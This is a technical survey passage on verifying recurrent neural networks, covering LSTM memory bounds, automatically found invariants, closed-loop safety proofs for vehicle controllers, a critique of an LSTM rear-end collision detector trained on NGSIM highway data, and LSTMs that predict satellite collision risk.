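The forget gate of a trained LSTM is not constant, but the weighted sum that enters it has a largest possible value, $z_{max}$, because the inputs and the hidden state are bounded. The gate therefore never exceeds $\sigma(z_{max})$, which is less than 1. Each step adds at most 1 to the size of the memory, so for any weights

$$|c| \le \frac{1}{1-\sigma(z_{max})} = 1 + e^{z_{max}}$$

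Every LSTM with bounded inputs thus has an inductive invariant, but the limit grows exponentially with the weights:

| Largest weighted sum | Largest forget gate | Limit on the memory |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 8.4 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 149 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 22,027 |

A gate that receives 50 hidden states with weights of 0.2 can reach a weighted sum of 10 before the inputs and the bias are added. A limit of 22,027 on the memory is useless because it only puts the hidden state between −1 and 1, which was already known. Even with a limit of 149, the planes that bound the product of the forget gate and the memory can be off by more than 70.

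The limit is so loose partly because the formula assumes that the gate stays at its maximum forever and that each step adds as much as possible. A trained gate may open fully only when little new content arrives. A set that links the memory to the hidden state could account for this, but it is harder to find than one number per unit.

Developers can't just forbid large forget gates either, because an LSTM needs them to retain information over many steps. A gate of 0.99 keeps 61% of the memory after 50 steps, whereas a gate of 0.881 keeps 0.2%.

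### Fading memory

If old memories fade quickly enough, a proof over a fixed horizon can cover a detector that never resets. When two copies of the one-unit cell receive the same inputs, the difference between their memories shrinks at each step to 0.881 of its previous size. If one copy has been running for hours, its memory is somewhere between 0 and 3.34. If the other starts empty, their memories differ by at most $3.34 \times 0.881^{50} \approx 0.006$ after 50 readings. A 50-step proof that leaves a margin of more than 0.006 in the memory therefore holds at every later time.

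With a forget gate of 0.99, the same reduction takes 631 readings, or more than five minutes at two readings a second. In a full LSTM, the difference also passes through the hidden state into the gates and the candidate, where it can grow, so a proof has to bound this feedback as well.

Bonassi and colleagues found a condition on the weights that limits it. They scale the inputs to lie between −1 and 1. For each gate, they add up the absolute values of all the weights and the bias of a unit, take the largest total in the layer and apply the sigmoid. This gives an upper limit for the gate, which is $\bar f$ for the forget gate, $\bar i$ for the input gate and $\bar o$ for the output gate. The condition is

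$$(1+\bar o)\,\bar f < 1 \qquad \text{and} \qquad (1+\bar o)\,\bar i\,\|U_g\|_1 < 1$$

where $\|U_g\|_1$ is the largest column sum of absolute values in the candidate's weights on the hidden state. In a network with several LSTM layers, it is enough for each layer to satisfy both inequalities.

The proof measures the state by the sum of the absolute values of all its entries, in $c$ and $h$ together. Let $\rho$ be the larger of the two left-hand sides. Each step multiplies the size of the state by at most $\rho$ and then adds at most a fixed amount $q$, which comes from the new input and the candidate's bias. After $k$ steps, a state of initial size $V_0$ has a size of at most

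$$\rho^k\, V_0 + \frac{q}{1-\rho}$$

The second term has the same form as the limit $m/(1-f)$ for the one-unit cell. This property, which control engineers call input-to-state stability, guarantees that bounded inputs keep the state bounded for all time and that the starting state eventually stops affecting the bound. The argument about the two copies needs a stronger guarantee, that copies with the same inputs converge. Under input-to-state stability alone, they could settle in different places within the bound. The bound may also be very loose, which is why Bonassi and colleagues estimated the range of outputs by sampling instead.

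The condition is restrictive. The sums of absolute values cannot be negative, so $\bar o$ is at least 0.5 and the first inequality requires $\bar f$ to be below 2/3. By symmetry, the forget gate also stays above 1/3. Each unit therefore retains less than a fifth of its memory after four steps and less than 2% after ten. Information can last longer by passing through the hidden state, but the second inequality limits this. The one-unit cell fails the condition, since $1.731 \times 0.881 = 1.52$, but its memory never exceeds 3.34, so a network that violates the condition may still be stable.

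Developers can test a finished network against the condition or enforce it during training. Bonassi and colleagues enforced it while training their five-unit model of the acid plant on 4,400 samples, and the model's predictions fitted the validation data to 98%. They did not train an unconstrained network for comparison, so it is unknown how much the condition reduced accuracy. Such a short memory would probably be enough for a network that only has to detect braking during the last second or two, but probably not for one that has to keep track of a hidden vehicle for ten seconds.

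### Invariants that a program finds

For larger networks, nobody can work out an invariant by hand. Jacoby and colleagues developed a program, RnnVerify, that guesses one and then checks the guess. It turns a recurrent ReLU network into a feedforward "snapshot" network by replacing each stored value with an ordinary input and adding one more input for the time $t$. Each stored value $s$ is then free to vary within bounds that grow linearly with time:

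$$\alpha_l\,(t-1) \le s \le \alpha_u\,(t-1)$$

A feedforward verifier checks whether a single step can break these bounds. If it can't, the bounds are an invariant, and the verifier then checks whether the snapshot network can violate the property while its stored values stay within them. In the toy network from the first section, the stored value grows by at most 3 per step, so $3(t-1)$ is a suitable upper bound. One step raises this to at most $3t$, the bound for the next time step.

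The bounds are too tight if a step can break them, and too loose if they hold but do not imply the property. For a single stored value, the program can find a good slope by binary search. The search is harder with several stored values, because each one affects all the units in its layer. In a two-unit example from Jacoby and colleagues, a slope of 8 for the first unit is valid only if the second unit's slope is 0. But the second unit needs a positive slope, and raising it to 2 invalidates the first unit's bound. RnnVerify therefore uses a mixed-integer linear program to choose all the slopes together.

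The group tested RnnVerify on six speaker-recognition networks. Each had about 220 neurons, with one or two recurrent layers that held two to eight stored values each. The inputs were 25 random points, each repeated for 2 to 20 time steps, and every number could change by up to 0.01 at each step. RnnVerify proved 1,919 of the 2,850 cases (67%) and was inconclusive on the rest. The median time was about five seconds. On a smaller network, it proved a property over 180 steps in 2.5 seconds, while a verifier based on unrolling had produced no result after 24 hours.

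These proofs show less than the word "robust" suggests. They show that the speaker with the second-highest score cannot overtake the one with the highest, but they don't rule out a third speaker doing so. They also cover only a chosen number of steps, because the bounds keep growing with time. The success rate fell on longer sequences because the bounds grew while the stored values mostly stayed about the same size. For an LSTM, a constant bound would often be a better guess. In the one-unit cell, the best linear bound after $t$ steps is $0.398\,t$, which is looser than the constant bound of 3.34 from the ninth step on.

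Zhang and colleagues use polytopes, which are shapes with flat sides, instead of separate bounds. Their network has seven ReLU units and imitates a neuroscience experiment in which subjects watch moving dots and judge whether the dots drift left or right. It runs for 110 steps: 10 of waiting, 50 of watching and 50 of answering. Because ReLU consists of two straight pieces, a program can calculate exactly where one step takes a polytope. But each step may cut the polytope into several pieces, and the number of pieces soon becomes very large.

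The program looks for an invariant as it runs. It takes a polytope and computes where one step leads. If the result lies inside the polytope, no later step can leave it while the inputs stay in the same range, so the program can stop following that polytope. Otherwise, it pushes the sides of the polytope outwards until they enclose the result, and tries again. If the polytope grows into the unsafe region, the program abandons it, takes one exact step and starts again from there.

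One property required the network to choose correctly whenever all the evidence pointed the same way. With a limit of 100 minutes per case, the program decided 27 of 30 cases with invariants and 23 without them. Simple intervals were enough for 19 cases, so the invariants raised the number of harder cases solved from four to eight out of eleven. In the remaining three, the polytopes acquired too many sides, but star sets decided each in about half a second. The other property allowed a single strong signal in the opposite direction. The program with invariants decided only 23 of 48 cases for this property, and exact star sets decided 29. The calculations used ordinary rounded arithmetic, so they are not strict proofs. The model checker Spacer, which calculates exactly, needed more than 20 hours for variants of the first property.

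Both groups used only ReLU networks, but checking an invariant doesn't require computing each step exactly. For an LSTM, a verifier could take a candidate set of memories and hidden states and use planes to over-approximate the states reachable from it in one step. If the over-approximation lies inside the candidate, the candidate is an invariant. The verifier can start with the candidate given by the limit $1 + e^{z_{max}}$ and then tighten it. In the one-unit cell, one step with the plane bound lowers the interval limit from 7.12 to $0.881 \times 7.12 + 0.464 = 6.74$, and further steps approach 3.89. Whether this works for a trained detector depends mainly on how close its forget gates come to 1.

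### Why a correct warning may not prevent a collision

An invariant for the LSTM can show that it always warns when the braking rule requires it, but whether the cars then collide depends on what happens after the warning. In the earlier example, with speeds of 30 and 20 metres per second and braking at 8 metres per second squared, the detector satisfies this property throughout and warns at a gap of 37.5 metres, exactly when the rule requires it. The front car brakes at that moment, but the rear driver takes one second to react. The cars collide 2.3 seconds after the warning, with the rear car still 18 metres per second faster.

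The warning also changes what the detector measures next. When the driver brakes in response, the rear car slows down and the gap may stop shrinking. If the detector then withdraws its warning, the driver may release the brake too early. Recordings made before the detector was in use contain no such sequences, because no driver was responding to its warnings.

Because the network's outputs affect the vehicle and its surroundings, a proof about collisions has to cover all three as a closed loop. *Verification of RNN-Based Neural Agent-Environment Systems* (Akintunde, Kevorchian and colleagues, 2019) does this for recurrent ReLU networks over a fixed number of steps. Its method unrolls the network and its environment together. At each step, the network receives all the observations so far and chooses an action, and the environment moves to its next state. The method encodes all of this as a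 mixed-integer linear program to check whether a bad state is reachable.

The test case was a network with 16 hidden units that had learned to balance a pendulum by pushing left or right with a force of 1. The property to verify was that a pendulum starting upright or leaning slightly to the right would not lean left by more than a given angle after a given number of steps. For an angle of about 2.6 degrees and three steps, the program found a counterexample. The pendulum started upright and at rest, the network pushed left three times in a row, and the pendulum fell.

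For this kind of network, the method is sound and complete up to the chosen number of steps, but only for the model of the pendulum. The true motion involves a sine, so the group approximated it with a small ReLU network. The longest runs had eight steps, at which point the program had 4,970 variables, compared with 273 for one step, because each step adds a new copy of the network's whole history. Eight steps would cover only four seconds for an agent that decides twice a second.

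### Collision freedom for unlimited time

Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, divide the proof into one part about physics and another about the network, which avoids following the loop step by step. The physical part defines a control envelope, a rule for which actions are allowed in each situation. The proof assistant KeYmaera X checks that any controller that obeys the envelope stays inside a safe invariant forever. The second part verifies that the network outputs an allowed action in every situation inside the invariant. This check only considers single decisions, but combined with the first part it proves safety for journeys of any length.

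*Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) gives a simple example. A car at position $p > 0$ must never reach zero, and its controller can choose any velocity $v$, which it does at least once every $T$ seconds. The envelope allows every $v$ with $p + Tv > 0$, since the car then stays above zero until the next decision. Verifying a network for this car means proving that the network's output $v$ satisfies this inequality whenever $p$ is positive.

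Teuber and colleagues applied the method to eight networks for avoiding collisions between aircraft, each with 270 ReLU units. The system chooses a network based on the last advice it gave the pilot, which gives it a simple form of memory outside the networks. For intruders in level flight, they proved two of the networks safe and found between 5,259 and 49,428 regions of counterexamples for each of the other six. In one counterexample, a network that had told the pilot to climb reversed its advice, and the aircraft came dangerously close six seconds later. The two proofs do not cover situations in which the network gives no advice, which would be the most dangerous error for a collision detector.

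Prebet and colleagues extended this work to highway driving. Let $d$ be the gap, $b_{ego}$ the braking that the rear car can always achieve, and $b_{lead}$ the hardest braking of the front car. The rear car may choose an acceleration $a$ for up to $T$ seconds if

$$d + \frac{v_{lead}^2}{2b_{lead}} \;>\; \frac{v_{ego}^2}{2b_{ego}} + \left(1+\frac{a}{b_{ego}}\right)\left(v_{ego}\,T + \frac{aT^2}{2}\right)$$

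and otherwise it must brake at $b_{ego}$ or harder. (A separate case covers a car that would stop within the $T$ seconds.) The last term is the distance the rear car travels before its next decision, adjusted for the change in its stopping distance. At 30 and 20 metres per second, with braking at 8 metres per second squared and a decision every half second, the rear car may keep its speed if the gap exceeds 46.25 metres. It may accelerate at 5 metres per second squared if the gap exceeds 56.6 metres.

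KeYmaera X confirmed that a car obeying this rule never hits the car in front, however long the journey lasts. The proof assumes a single straight lane and exact measurements. It also assumes that neither car reverses or exceeds a maximum speed, and that the front car never brakes harder than $b_{lead}$. The rear car must decide at least once every $T$ seconds and must not start when a crash is already unavoidable. The group also proved a corresponding rule for a car approaching from behind, which the controller avoids by accelerating. But each proof involves only one other car, and with one car close in front and another close behind, the first rule may require braking while the second requires accelerating.

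The proof covers the rule, but the two neural networks that Prebet and colleagues tested violated it. Both are feedforward networks that choose between braking, keeping speed and accelerating based on current positions and speeds, with no memory of earlier readings. The verifier found 14,917 regions in which the first network chose a forbidden action. Simulations started from these regions produced 538 crashes in normal traffic, all of which braking would have prevented, and 3,593 when the front car made an emergency stop. These failures were partly due to the training simulator, in which cars hardly ever brake suddenly.

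The group then trained a smaller network with frequent emergency stops. It had no crashes in 1,000 test drives behind a braking car, but the verifier found 11,059 regions of forbidden actions. Simulations from those regions led to 8,713 crashes when the front car braked.

Some counterexamples pointed to faults in the simulator instead. In 221 cases, the car crashed even though it braked as the rule required. These crashes disappeared when the group simulated the motion in smaller time steps. With the simulator's original settings, the "brake" action could also make the car accelerate, because it only lowered a target speed. For example, if a car was travelling at 10 metres per second with a target of 20, braking would lower the target to 15 and the car would still speed up.

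The proved rule can protect a car even if its network fails verification. Prebet and colleagues added a monitor that checks each action the network selects and replaces forbidden ones with braking. When following a braking car, the first network crashed in 996 of 1,000 simulated drives without the monitor and in none with it.

### Adding a memory to the loop

An LSTM would be harder to check, because its decision depends on its memory as well as on the current traffic. The verifier would have to consider every traffic situation in the physical invariant together with every memory in the network's own invariant. This is sound, but it includes pairs that cannot occur, such as a front car that has just braked hard and a memory of that car accelerating. The check might therefore fail even if the network is safe for every pair that can occur.

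A detector that resets its memory avoids this difficulty because its memory depends only on the latest ten readings. The verifier can check that the network brakes whenever the envelope requires it, for every physically possible sequence of ten readings that ends inside the physical invariant. These sequences have a fixed length, so the methods for unrolled LSTMs apply, and a proof would still cover journeys of any length. The car would need another safeguard, such as the monitor, until the first ten readings are complete.

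If the detector only warns a human driver, the time $T$ must also include the reaction time. With half a second between readings, one second to react and no acceleration in the meantime, the required gap at 30 and 20 metres per second rises from 31.25 to 76.25 metres. No property of the network can protect a driver who reacts more slowly or brakes less hard than the proof assumes.

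## Test case: near-collisions on a highway

In *Verification of LSTM Neural Networks with Non-linear Activation Functions*, Moradkhani and colleagues tested their method on a detector for rear-end collisions. They trained an LSTM on recorded traffic and used iSAT to search for inputs on which the network disagreed with a braking rule. The rule supplied both the training labels and the property to be verified, so it determines the required answer for any input.

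### The recordings and the network

The recordings come from Next Generation Simulation (NGSIM), a US government programme that collected data for modelling how drivers behave. According to the Federal Highway Administration's *US Highway 101 Dataset* (2007), eight video cameras on a 36-storey building filmed about 640 metres of the Hollywood Freeway in Los Angeles, with five main lanes, on 15 June 2005. The recordings run from 7:50 to 8:35 a.m., as congestion built to its peak. Software extracted each vehicle's position ten times a second. The data also include each vehicle's speed, acceleration, lane, length and the identity of the vehicle ahead.

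Moradkhani and colleagues used 1,048,576 records, exactly as many rows as an Excel worksheet can hold. Someone probably opened a larger file in Excel, which cut off the rest. Rizaldi and colleagues had 3,915,006 data points from the same highway.

The detector's inputs are the frame number, the lane, and the position, speed and acceleration of the rear car and the car in front. The frame number and the positions tie the detector to this recording. The frame number counts video frames, which has no meaning in a moving car. The positions are distances along the filmed stretch, so the network has to learn to subtract one from the other to get the gap between the cars, and it has no training data for positions beyond the end of the stretch.

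The network has 50 LSTM units and three fully connected layers, and it reads four time steps. Training examples that satisfied the braking rule were labeled "unsafe".

Accuracy on the test set was about 98%. The paper leaves out several figures that a reader would need to interpret this result or repeat the experiment:

| | Published | Not published |
|---|---|---|
| Data | 1,048,576 records | Size of the test set, share of unsafe examples |
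| Sequences | Four time steps | Time between readings |
| Network | 50 LSTM units, three further layers | Width and activation functions of the further layers |
| Braking rule | The formula | The deceleration $a$ |
| Accuracy | About 98% | How many errors were missed warnings |
| Input region | Each input has a lower and an upper bound | The bounds |

Moradkhani's dissertation is the first place to look for the missing figures.

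The labels depend only on the latest gap and speeds, so a perfect detector would ignore the first three of the four readings. If the readings are consecutive records, they also span only 0.3 seconds, in which a car braking at 8 metres per second squared slows by 2.4 metres per second. Moradkhani and colleagues chose an LSTM because the data are time series, but an ordinary feedforward network, which has no memory, could have learned the same labels from the last reading alone.

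### Two queries

The group asked iSAT to look for two kinds of disagreement. The first query looks for a missed warning, in which the rule requires braking but the score for "unsafe" is no higher than the score for "safe":

$$0 \le d \cdot a \le v_{ego}\,(v_{ego} - v_{lead}) \quad \text{and} \quad s_{unsafe} \le s_{safe}$$

The second looks for a false warning, where the detector warns even though the rule does not require braking. The experiments ran on a computer with a laptop processor from 2013.

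| Query | Answer | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Is a missed warning possible? | Candidate solution | 120 seconds |
| Is a false warning possible? | Unsatisfiable | 200 seconds |

Moradkhani and colleagues conclude that the detector can never give a false warning but can miss a necessary one, which they call a highly critical problem.

### The missed warning

In the candidate solution, the rear car is at 148 metres travelling at 22 metres per second, the front car is at 155 metres travelling at 1 metre per second, and the detector does not warn. The right-hand side of the rule is $22 \times 21 = 462$ and the gap is 7 metres, so the rule requires braking for any deceleration $a$ up to 66 metres per second squared. No car can brake nearly that hard, so the unpublished value of $a$ does not affect the result.

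By this point, though, a warning would be useless. The cars are closing at 21 metres per second and will touch in a third of a second. Stopping within 7 metres would take a deceleration of about 35 metres per second squared, more than four times what tyres allow. With $a = 8$, the rule already requires braking at a gap of 57.75 metres. The published solution does not show whether the detector warned at 50 or 40 metres, which a driver would want to know.

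The example is also incomplete. The detector takes four readings as input, each with a frame number, a lane and two accelerations as well as the positions and speeds. The paper gives only the positions and speeds from one reading, so readers cannot run the example through the network. It also doesn't report whether the group did this, which matters because iSAT's candidate solutions may be spurious. The solver also tries shorter sequences first, so it may have found this candidate before the fourth reading, and therefore before the detector gives its verdict.

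The four published values are whole numbers, although iSAT normally returns intervals. If the group rounded them, the original solution may differ slightly. If they declared the inputs as integers, which iSAT allows, the second answer rules out false warnings only for whole-number inputs.

Two real cars are very unlikely to have been in this situation during the recordings, because they would have crashed a moment later. Measurement errors could still have produced similar numbers in the data. Moradkhani and colleagues call the missed warning a wrong generalisation from the training points, but they do not report how close the nearest training point was. Searching the recordings for the most similar sequence would show this. If the candidate is genuine, a test set drawn from ordinary traffic would not reveal this kind of failure.

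### Does the detector ever warn?

The proof that false warnings are impossible is the more surprising result, because a trained network normally errs on both sides of the rule's boundary. The solver found no false warning for any combination of frame number, lane, accelerations and earlier readings, none of which affect the rule.

If the proof is correct and its input region includes the test data, all the errors on the test set were missed warnings. About 2% of the test examples were errors, so at least that share must have been labeled "unsafe". Rizaldi and colleagues found an unsafe distance in only 0.26% of their data points.

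All of the published results are consistent with a detector that never warns. Such a detector would miss every unsafe case, give no false warnings, and be 98% accurate if 2% of the test examples were unsafe. The results could also fit a detector that warns only in the most clear-cut cases, but the missed warning at 7 metres was about as clear-cut as a case can be.

The braking rule gives another reason for suspicion, because it does not require braking when the gap is negative, with the "front" car behind the rear one. If the input region allows such positions, the proof implies that the detector never warns at a negative gap. Because the scores change continuously with the inputs, the detector then cannot warn at a gap of exactly zero either, whatever the speeds. A detector that had learned to warn more strongly as the gap shrinks would not behave like this. The group may have excluded negative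 gaps, but the paper does not mention doing so.

The solver also needed little more than three minutes for the proof. In the train-braking tests by Grundt and colleagues, iSAT had up to four hours for each feedforward network but proved correct braking over a range of speeds for only six of 16, and those networks lacked the LSTM's products and four time steps. The short solving time would be easy to explain if the score for "safe" were far above the score for "unsafe" everywhere, because even rough intervals could then prove that the detector never warns.

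None of this is conclusive. The printed equations contain errors, so the solver may have received a different network from the one the group trained, in which case the proof implies nothing about the test results. The paper doesn't report either of two simple checks that would settle whether the detector works at all. The group could count the detector's warnings on the test set, or use the solver to check whether the score for "unsafe" can ever exceed the score for "safe".

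### Feet, metres and car lengths

The paper prints a few rows of the recordings without units, but the lengths and positions make sense only in feet. The vehicles are 14 to 17 units long, and a 14-foot car is 4.3 metres long. One vehicle is at position 2,154.879 on a stretch of 640 metres, which is 2,100 feet. The speeds must then be in feet per second. The highest one printed, 51.31, is 56 kilometres per hour in that unit, but would be 185 kilometres per hour if it were in metres per second.

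Moradkhani and colleagues give their candidate solution in metres and metres per second but do not mention converting the data from feet. If they left the data in feet, the rule still works as long as $a$ is also in feet, because both sides of the inequality scale by the same factor. But if they combined distances and speeds in feet with a deceleration of 8 metres per second squared, the rule would require 3.28 times the intended gap, or 123 metres instead of 37.5 for speeds of 30 and 20 metres per second. This mistake would label many more examples unsafe, which might help explain why at least 2% were unsafe.

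The candidate solution would also describe a different situation if its values were in feet. The rear car would be travelling at 24 kilometres per hour. NGSIM records the position of the front of each vehicle, so the front of the rear car would be 7 feet behind the front of a car about 14 feet long, and the two cars would overlap.

Even in metres, the difference between two front positions overstates the gap by the length of the car in front. The paper mentions no correction for this, and vehicle length is not one of the detector's inputs. Without the correction, the labels are too lenient in slow traffic. If the rear car is travelling at 10 metres per second, the front car is travelling at 5, and both can brake at 8 metres per second squared, the true safe gap is 4.7 metres. The rule requires braking at 6.25 metres, but if that distance is measured from front to front and the car in front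 is 4.3 metres long, the real gap is less than 2 metres. The rule would therefore label an example with a real gap of 3 metres "safe", although the cars would collide if both braked hard.

The flaw in the braking rule adds some distance, but with these numbers the added distance makes up for the missing car length only when the speeds differ by more than about 8.3 metres per second. The difference is usually smaller in congested traffic.

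### Vehicles that share a number

Moradkhani and colleagues call the vehicle number unique and suggest filtering by it to follow a car over time. The rows they print show that this is unsafe, because two vehicles appear to share a number. In frame 1911, vehicle 288 is almost stationary at position 313.651. In frame 1948, 3.7 seconds later, vehicle 288 is listed at 699.007, which would require an average speed of 32 metres per second from near standstill. The vehicle in the later frame is also half a foot longer, nearly a foot wider and in a different lane.

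These are clearly two vehicles with the same number. They may come from different recording periods, or different roads, because the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Next Generation Simulation (NGSIM) Vehicle Trajectories and Supporting Data* covers two highways and two city streets.

If the group built its sequences from the vehicle number alone, some sequences mix readings from two vehicles. Looking up the car in front by its number could cause a similar mix-up, giving a gap between cars that were never on the same road. The paper does not describe how the group built the sequences, so it is unclear whether this happened. A check for impossible jumps in position would find most such errors.

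### Errors in the recorded speeds and accelerations

The recordings also contain measurement errors. The cameras measured only positions, so speeds and accelerations have to be calculated from them. *Estimating Acceleration and Lane-Changing Dynamics Based on NGSIM Trajectory Data* (2008) warns that this calculation greatly increases the noise. If one position is wrong by 10 centimetres and readings are a tenth of a second apart, the speeds calculated on either side of it are wrong by 1 metre per second in opposite directions, and the acceleration is wrong by 20 metres per second squared. Smoothing reduces such errors, and the article proposes a method for it.

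*On the assessment of vehicle trajectory data accuracy* (Punzo, Borzacchiello and Ciuffo, 2011) tested all the NGSIM datasets for consistency. According to the summary of the results in *Exploring the impact of microscopic features of traffic on macroscopic patterns* (Punzo, 2014), between 4.0% and 12.4% of the pairs of leading and following vehicles had physically impossible spacing, depending on the dataset. *Making NGSIM data usable for studies on traffic flow theory* (Montanino and Punzo, 2013) describes the data as "massively affected by measurement errors" in the vehicles' positions.

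Punzo reports that in the raw data for one dataset from Interstate 80, another highway in the same programme, 7% of accelerations were below −5 metres per second squared and 13% were above 3. For 7% of vehicles, the smallest recorded spacing was negative. These percentages may not apply to Highway 101, but the programme used the same video software on both roads. The Federal Highway Administration also describes a systematic error in such trajectories that grows as vehicles slow down, which is a particular concern for a recording of congestion.

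Researchers often ignored these problems. Punzo found that of 19 journal articles since 2012 that used NGSIM trajectories, only five filtered the data. *A critical evaluation of the Next Generation Simulation (NGSIM) vehicle trajectory dataset* (Coifman and Li, 2017) notes that a growing minority of researchers had found unrealistic relationships in the data, but that the dataset had still become the standard in the field. Moradkhani and colleagues do not mention filtering.

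Measurement errors have a limited effect on this experiment because the group calculated each label from the same numbers that the network receives. A wrong speed changes both the input and the label, so the label still agrees with the rule. Once the network and the input region are fixed, the solver's answers do not depend on the recordings.

The errors matter when someone applies the results to real traffic. In the example with speeds of 10 and 5 metres per second, reading the rear car's speed as 11 raises the required distance from 6.25 to 8.25 metres. Reading it as 9 lowers the distance to 4.5 metres, so even a detector that follows the rule perfectly would warn too late. If the group took the bounds of the input region from the smallest and largest recorded values, a few absurd readings would also make the region much wider than real traffic requires.

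### What a detector trained on a rule can test

The braking rule could replace this detector, so the experiment is useful mainly as a test of the verification method. It suits that purpose well because a short calculation is enough to check whether a reported failure is real, while in most applications of neural networks someone has to judge. An engineer can also plant an error, for example by training the network with wrong labels for one range of speeds, and check that the solver finds it.

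The experiment shows that iSAT can process the constraints for a 50-unit LSTM and return answers within minutes. It is only weak evidence that the method can verify a working detector, because the published results do not establish that this detector works. A stronger test would use a task that requires memory. For instance, the labels could record whether the gap becomes too short within the next two seconds, which depends partly on whether the front car has been braking. The property could still use the braking rule with a margin.

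No replication of the experiment seems to have appeared by October 2026, nor any larger study that verifies an LSTM for traffic. The 2025 highway study by Prebet, Teuber and Platzer is the closest, but its networks have no memory. A replication would take few resources, since the recordings are still public and both queries finished within minutes on an old laptop processor. It would need to include the trained weights, the input bounds and the solver's input files so that others could check the answers.

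## Test case: close approaches between satellites and debris

In their second case study, Moradkhani and colleagues verified LSTMs that predict the risk of a collision in orbit. According to the European Space Agency (ESA, 2026), surveillance networks regularly track about 47,360 objects, and there are about 15,800 working satellites. ESA also estimates that 1.5 million pieces of debris measure between 1 and 10 centimetres. In its annual *Space Environment Report*, ESA (2026) describes the collision risk in the most used orbits as significant, because launches are increasing, satellites cluster at the same altitudes, and debris stays in orbit for a long time.

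*Spacecraft Collision Avoidance Challenge* (Uriot, Abay and colleagues, 2020) describes how ESA handles close approaches. When a US military centre predicts that an object will pass near a satellite, it sends the operator a conjunction data message. The message gives the time of closest approach, the predicted miss distance, and the positions and velocities of both objects with their uncertainties. ESA uses these to calculate a collision probability. About three new messages arrive each day, usually for a week, and the uncertainty tends to shrink as the time of closest approach nears.

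The operator has to decide whether to move the satellite. ESA starts planning a manoeuvre about two days ahead, and considers one when the collision probability reaches a threshold between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴, depending on the mission. A collision with an object more than 10 centimetres across would most likely destroy the satellite, but an unnecessary manoeuvre wastes fuel and interrupts the mission. Metz, Letizia and Simon (2021) report in *Implementation and Comparison of Data-Based Methods for Collision Avoidance in Satellite Operations* that a typical spacecraft receives hundreds of warnings a week, while ESA's satellites make about two avoidance manoeuvres a year each. An LSTM would help operators decide if it could predict from the early messages how an approach will develop.

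### How the collision probability behaves

Mashiku, Newman and Highsmith, in *NASA Conjunction Assessment Risk Analysis (CARA) Compendium for Artificial Intelligence*, explain the usual calculation. It considers the plane perpendicular to the relative velocity of the two objects and combines their position uncertainties into one bell-shaped distribution. The collision probability is the share of this distribution that falls inside a circle whose radius $R$ is the combined size of the objects. If the uncertainty has the same standard deviation $\sigma$ in every direction, and $R$ is much smaller than $\sigma$, the probability for a predicted miss distance $m$ is approximately

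$$P \approx \frac{R^2}{2\sigma^2}\, e^{-m^2/(2\sigma^2)}$$

For a combined radius of 10 metres and a predicted miss distance of 500 metres, this gives:

| Uncertainty $\sigma$ | Collision probability |
|---|---|
| 5,000 m | 2.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 1,000 m | 4.4 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 350 m | 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 100 m | 1.9 × 10⁻⁸ |

As tracking improves, the probability first rises above the threshold for a manoeuvre and then falls almost to zero, although the predicted miss distance never changes. The probability in the first row is low because poor tracking spreads the distribution so widely that little of it falls inside the circle. Analysts call this effect dilution, and a detector that classifies every low probability as safe would not account for it.

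### ESA's competition

In October 2019, ESA released messages from four years of operations and invited the public to predict the final risk of each approach, defined as the probability calculated from the last message available. The database contained 199,082 messages about 15,321 approaches, with 103 attributes per message. Over two months, 96 teams made 862 submissions.

Few approaches ended with a high risk. Thirty had a final collision probability of at least 10⁻⁴, 131 had at least 10⁻⁵ and 515 had at least 10⁻⁶. To get more high-risk examples, Uriot and colleagues set the competition's threshold at 10⁻⁶, which is lower than the values at which ESA considers a manoeuvre. They express the risk as a base-10 logarithm, so the threshold is −6.

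For the test, teams could use only messages sent at least two days before the closest approach, and each approach's last message had to date from the final day. Of the 515 high-risk approaches, 216 met these conditions. ESA put 150 of them in the test set and left the other 66 for training, along with the 299 that did not meet the conditions.

A model that always predicted a low risk would be right for 97% of the database, so accuracy was useless as a score. The competition used this one instead, where lower is better:

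$$L = \frac{\text{MSE}}{F_2}, \qquad F_2 = \frac{5pq}{4p+q}$$

MSE is the mean squared error of the predicted logarithm, taken only over the approaches whose final risk was high. The precision $p$ is the share of high-risk predictions that were correct, and the recall $q$ is the share of high-risk approaches that the model found. $F_2$ gives more weight to recall because a missed danger is worse than a false alarm. $F_2$ is 0.75 when the precision is 0.6 and the recall is 0.8, but 0.63 when the values are swapped. If a model never predicts a high risk, $F_2$ is zero and the score is infinitely bad.

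The natural benchmark for such a model is a forecast that repeats the latest risk. It needs no training and can be hard to beat when little new information arrives. Metz and colleagues found that only 49% of the messages contained new tracking data on the debris. Between updates, the uncertainty about the debris's position stays almost constant.

### What LSTMs have achieved on these messages

Metz and colleagues predicted the uncertainty in the debris's final position instead of the risk, so that they could train on all approaches, not only the few dangerous ones. They compared an LSTM with a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. The uncertainty along the orbit is often several kilometres, and the typical error in predicting it was 6,560 metres for the LSTM and 6,567 metres for the random forest. Both methods failed when the debris went unobserved for days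 and a new observation after the two-day cut-off then sharply reduced the uncertainty.

They then used the random forest's predictions to calculate collision probabilities. This identified 72 of 95 high-risk approaches and gave 35 false alarms. The calculation used the satellite's final position data, which an operator would not have two days ahead, so the result is somewhat optimistic.

Mashiku and colleagues trained LSTMs on NASA's messages to predict the miss distance. The best version made predictions about 1.8 days ahead, with an average error of 211 metres and a maximum error of 2,480 metres. Even the average error is large for a decision that can depend on whether objects pass within 100 metres of each other. Only 27 of the 782 approaches in the data were high-risk. In a related experiment, simpler networks that combined many parameters classified risk only marginally better than a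 threshold on the collision probability. The group concluded that none of its methods was ready for operational use, because there were too few reliable outcomes to learn from and operators could not see the reasons for a prediction.

In *Comparative Analysis of Collision Avoidance Decision-Making Across Organizations*, Ravi, Frueh and colleagues (2025) simulated 8,000 approaches to make up for the shortage of outcomes. In half of them, the objects passed within 50 metres of each other, which counted as a collision. In the other half, they missed by up to 500 metres. An LSTM with 100 units used three messages, the last from about 1.5 days before the closest approach, to determine whether the satellite should manoeuvre. On 1,600 test approaches, its recall was 0.93 and its precision 0.84. A simple rule, to manoeuvre if any of the last three probabilities exceeded 10⁻³, had the same precision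 but a recall of only 0.33.

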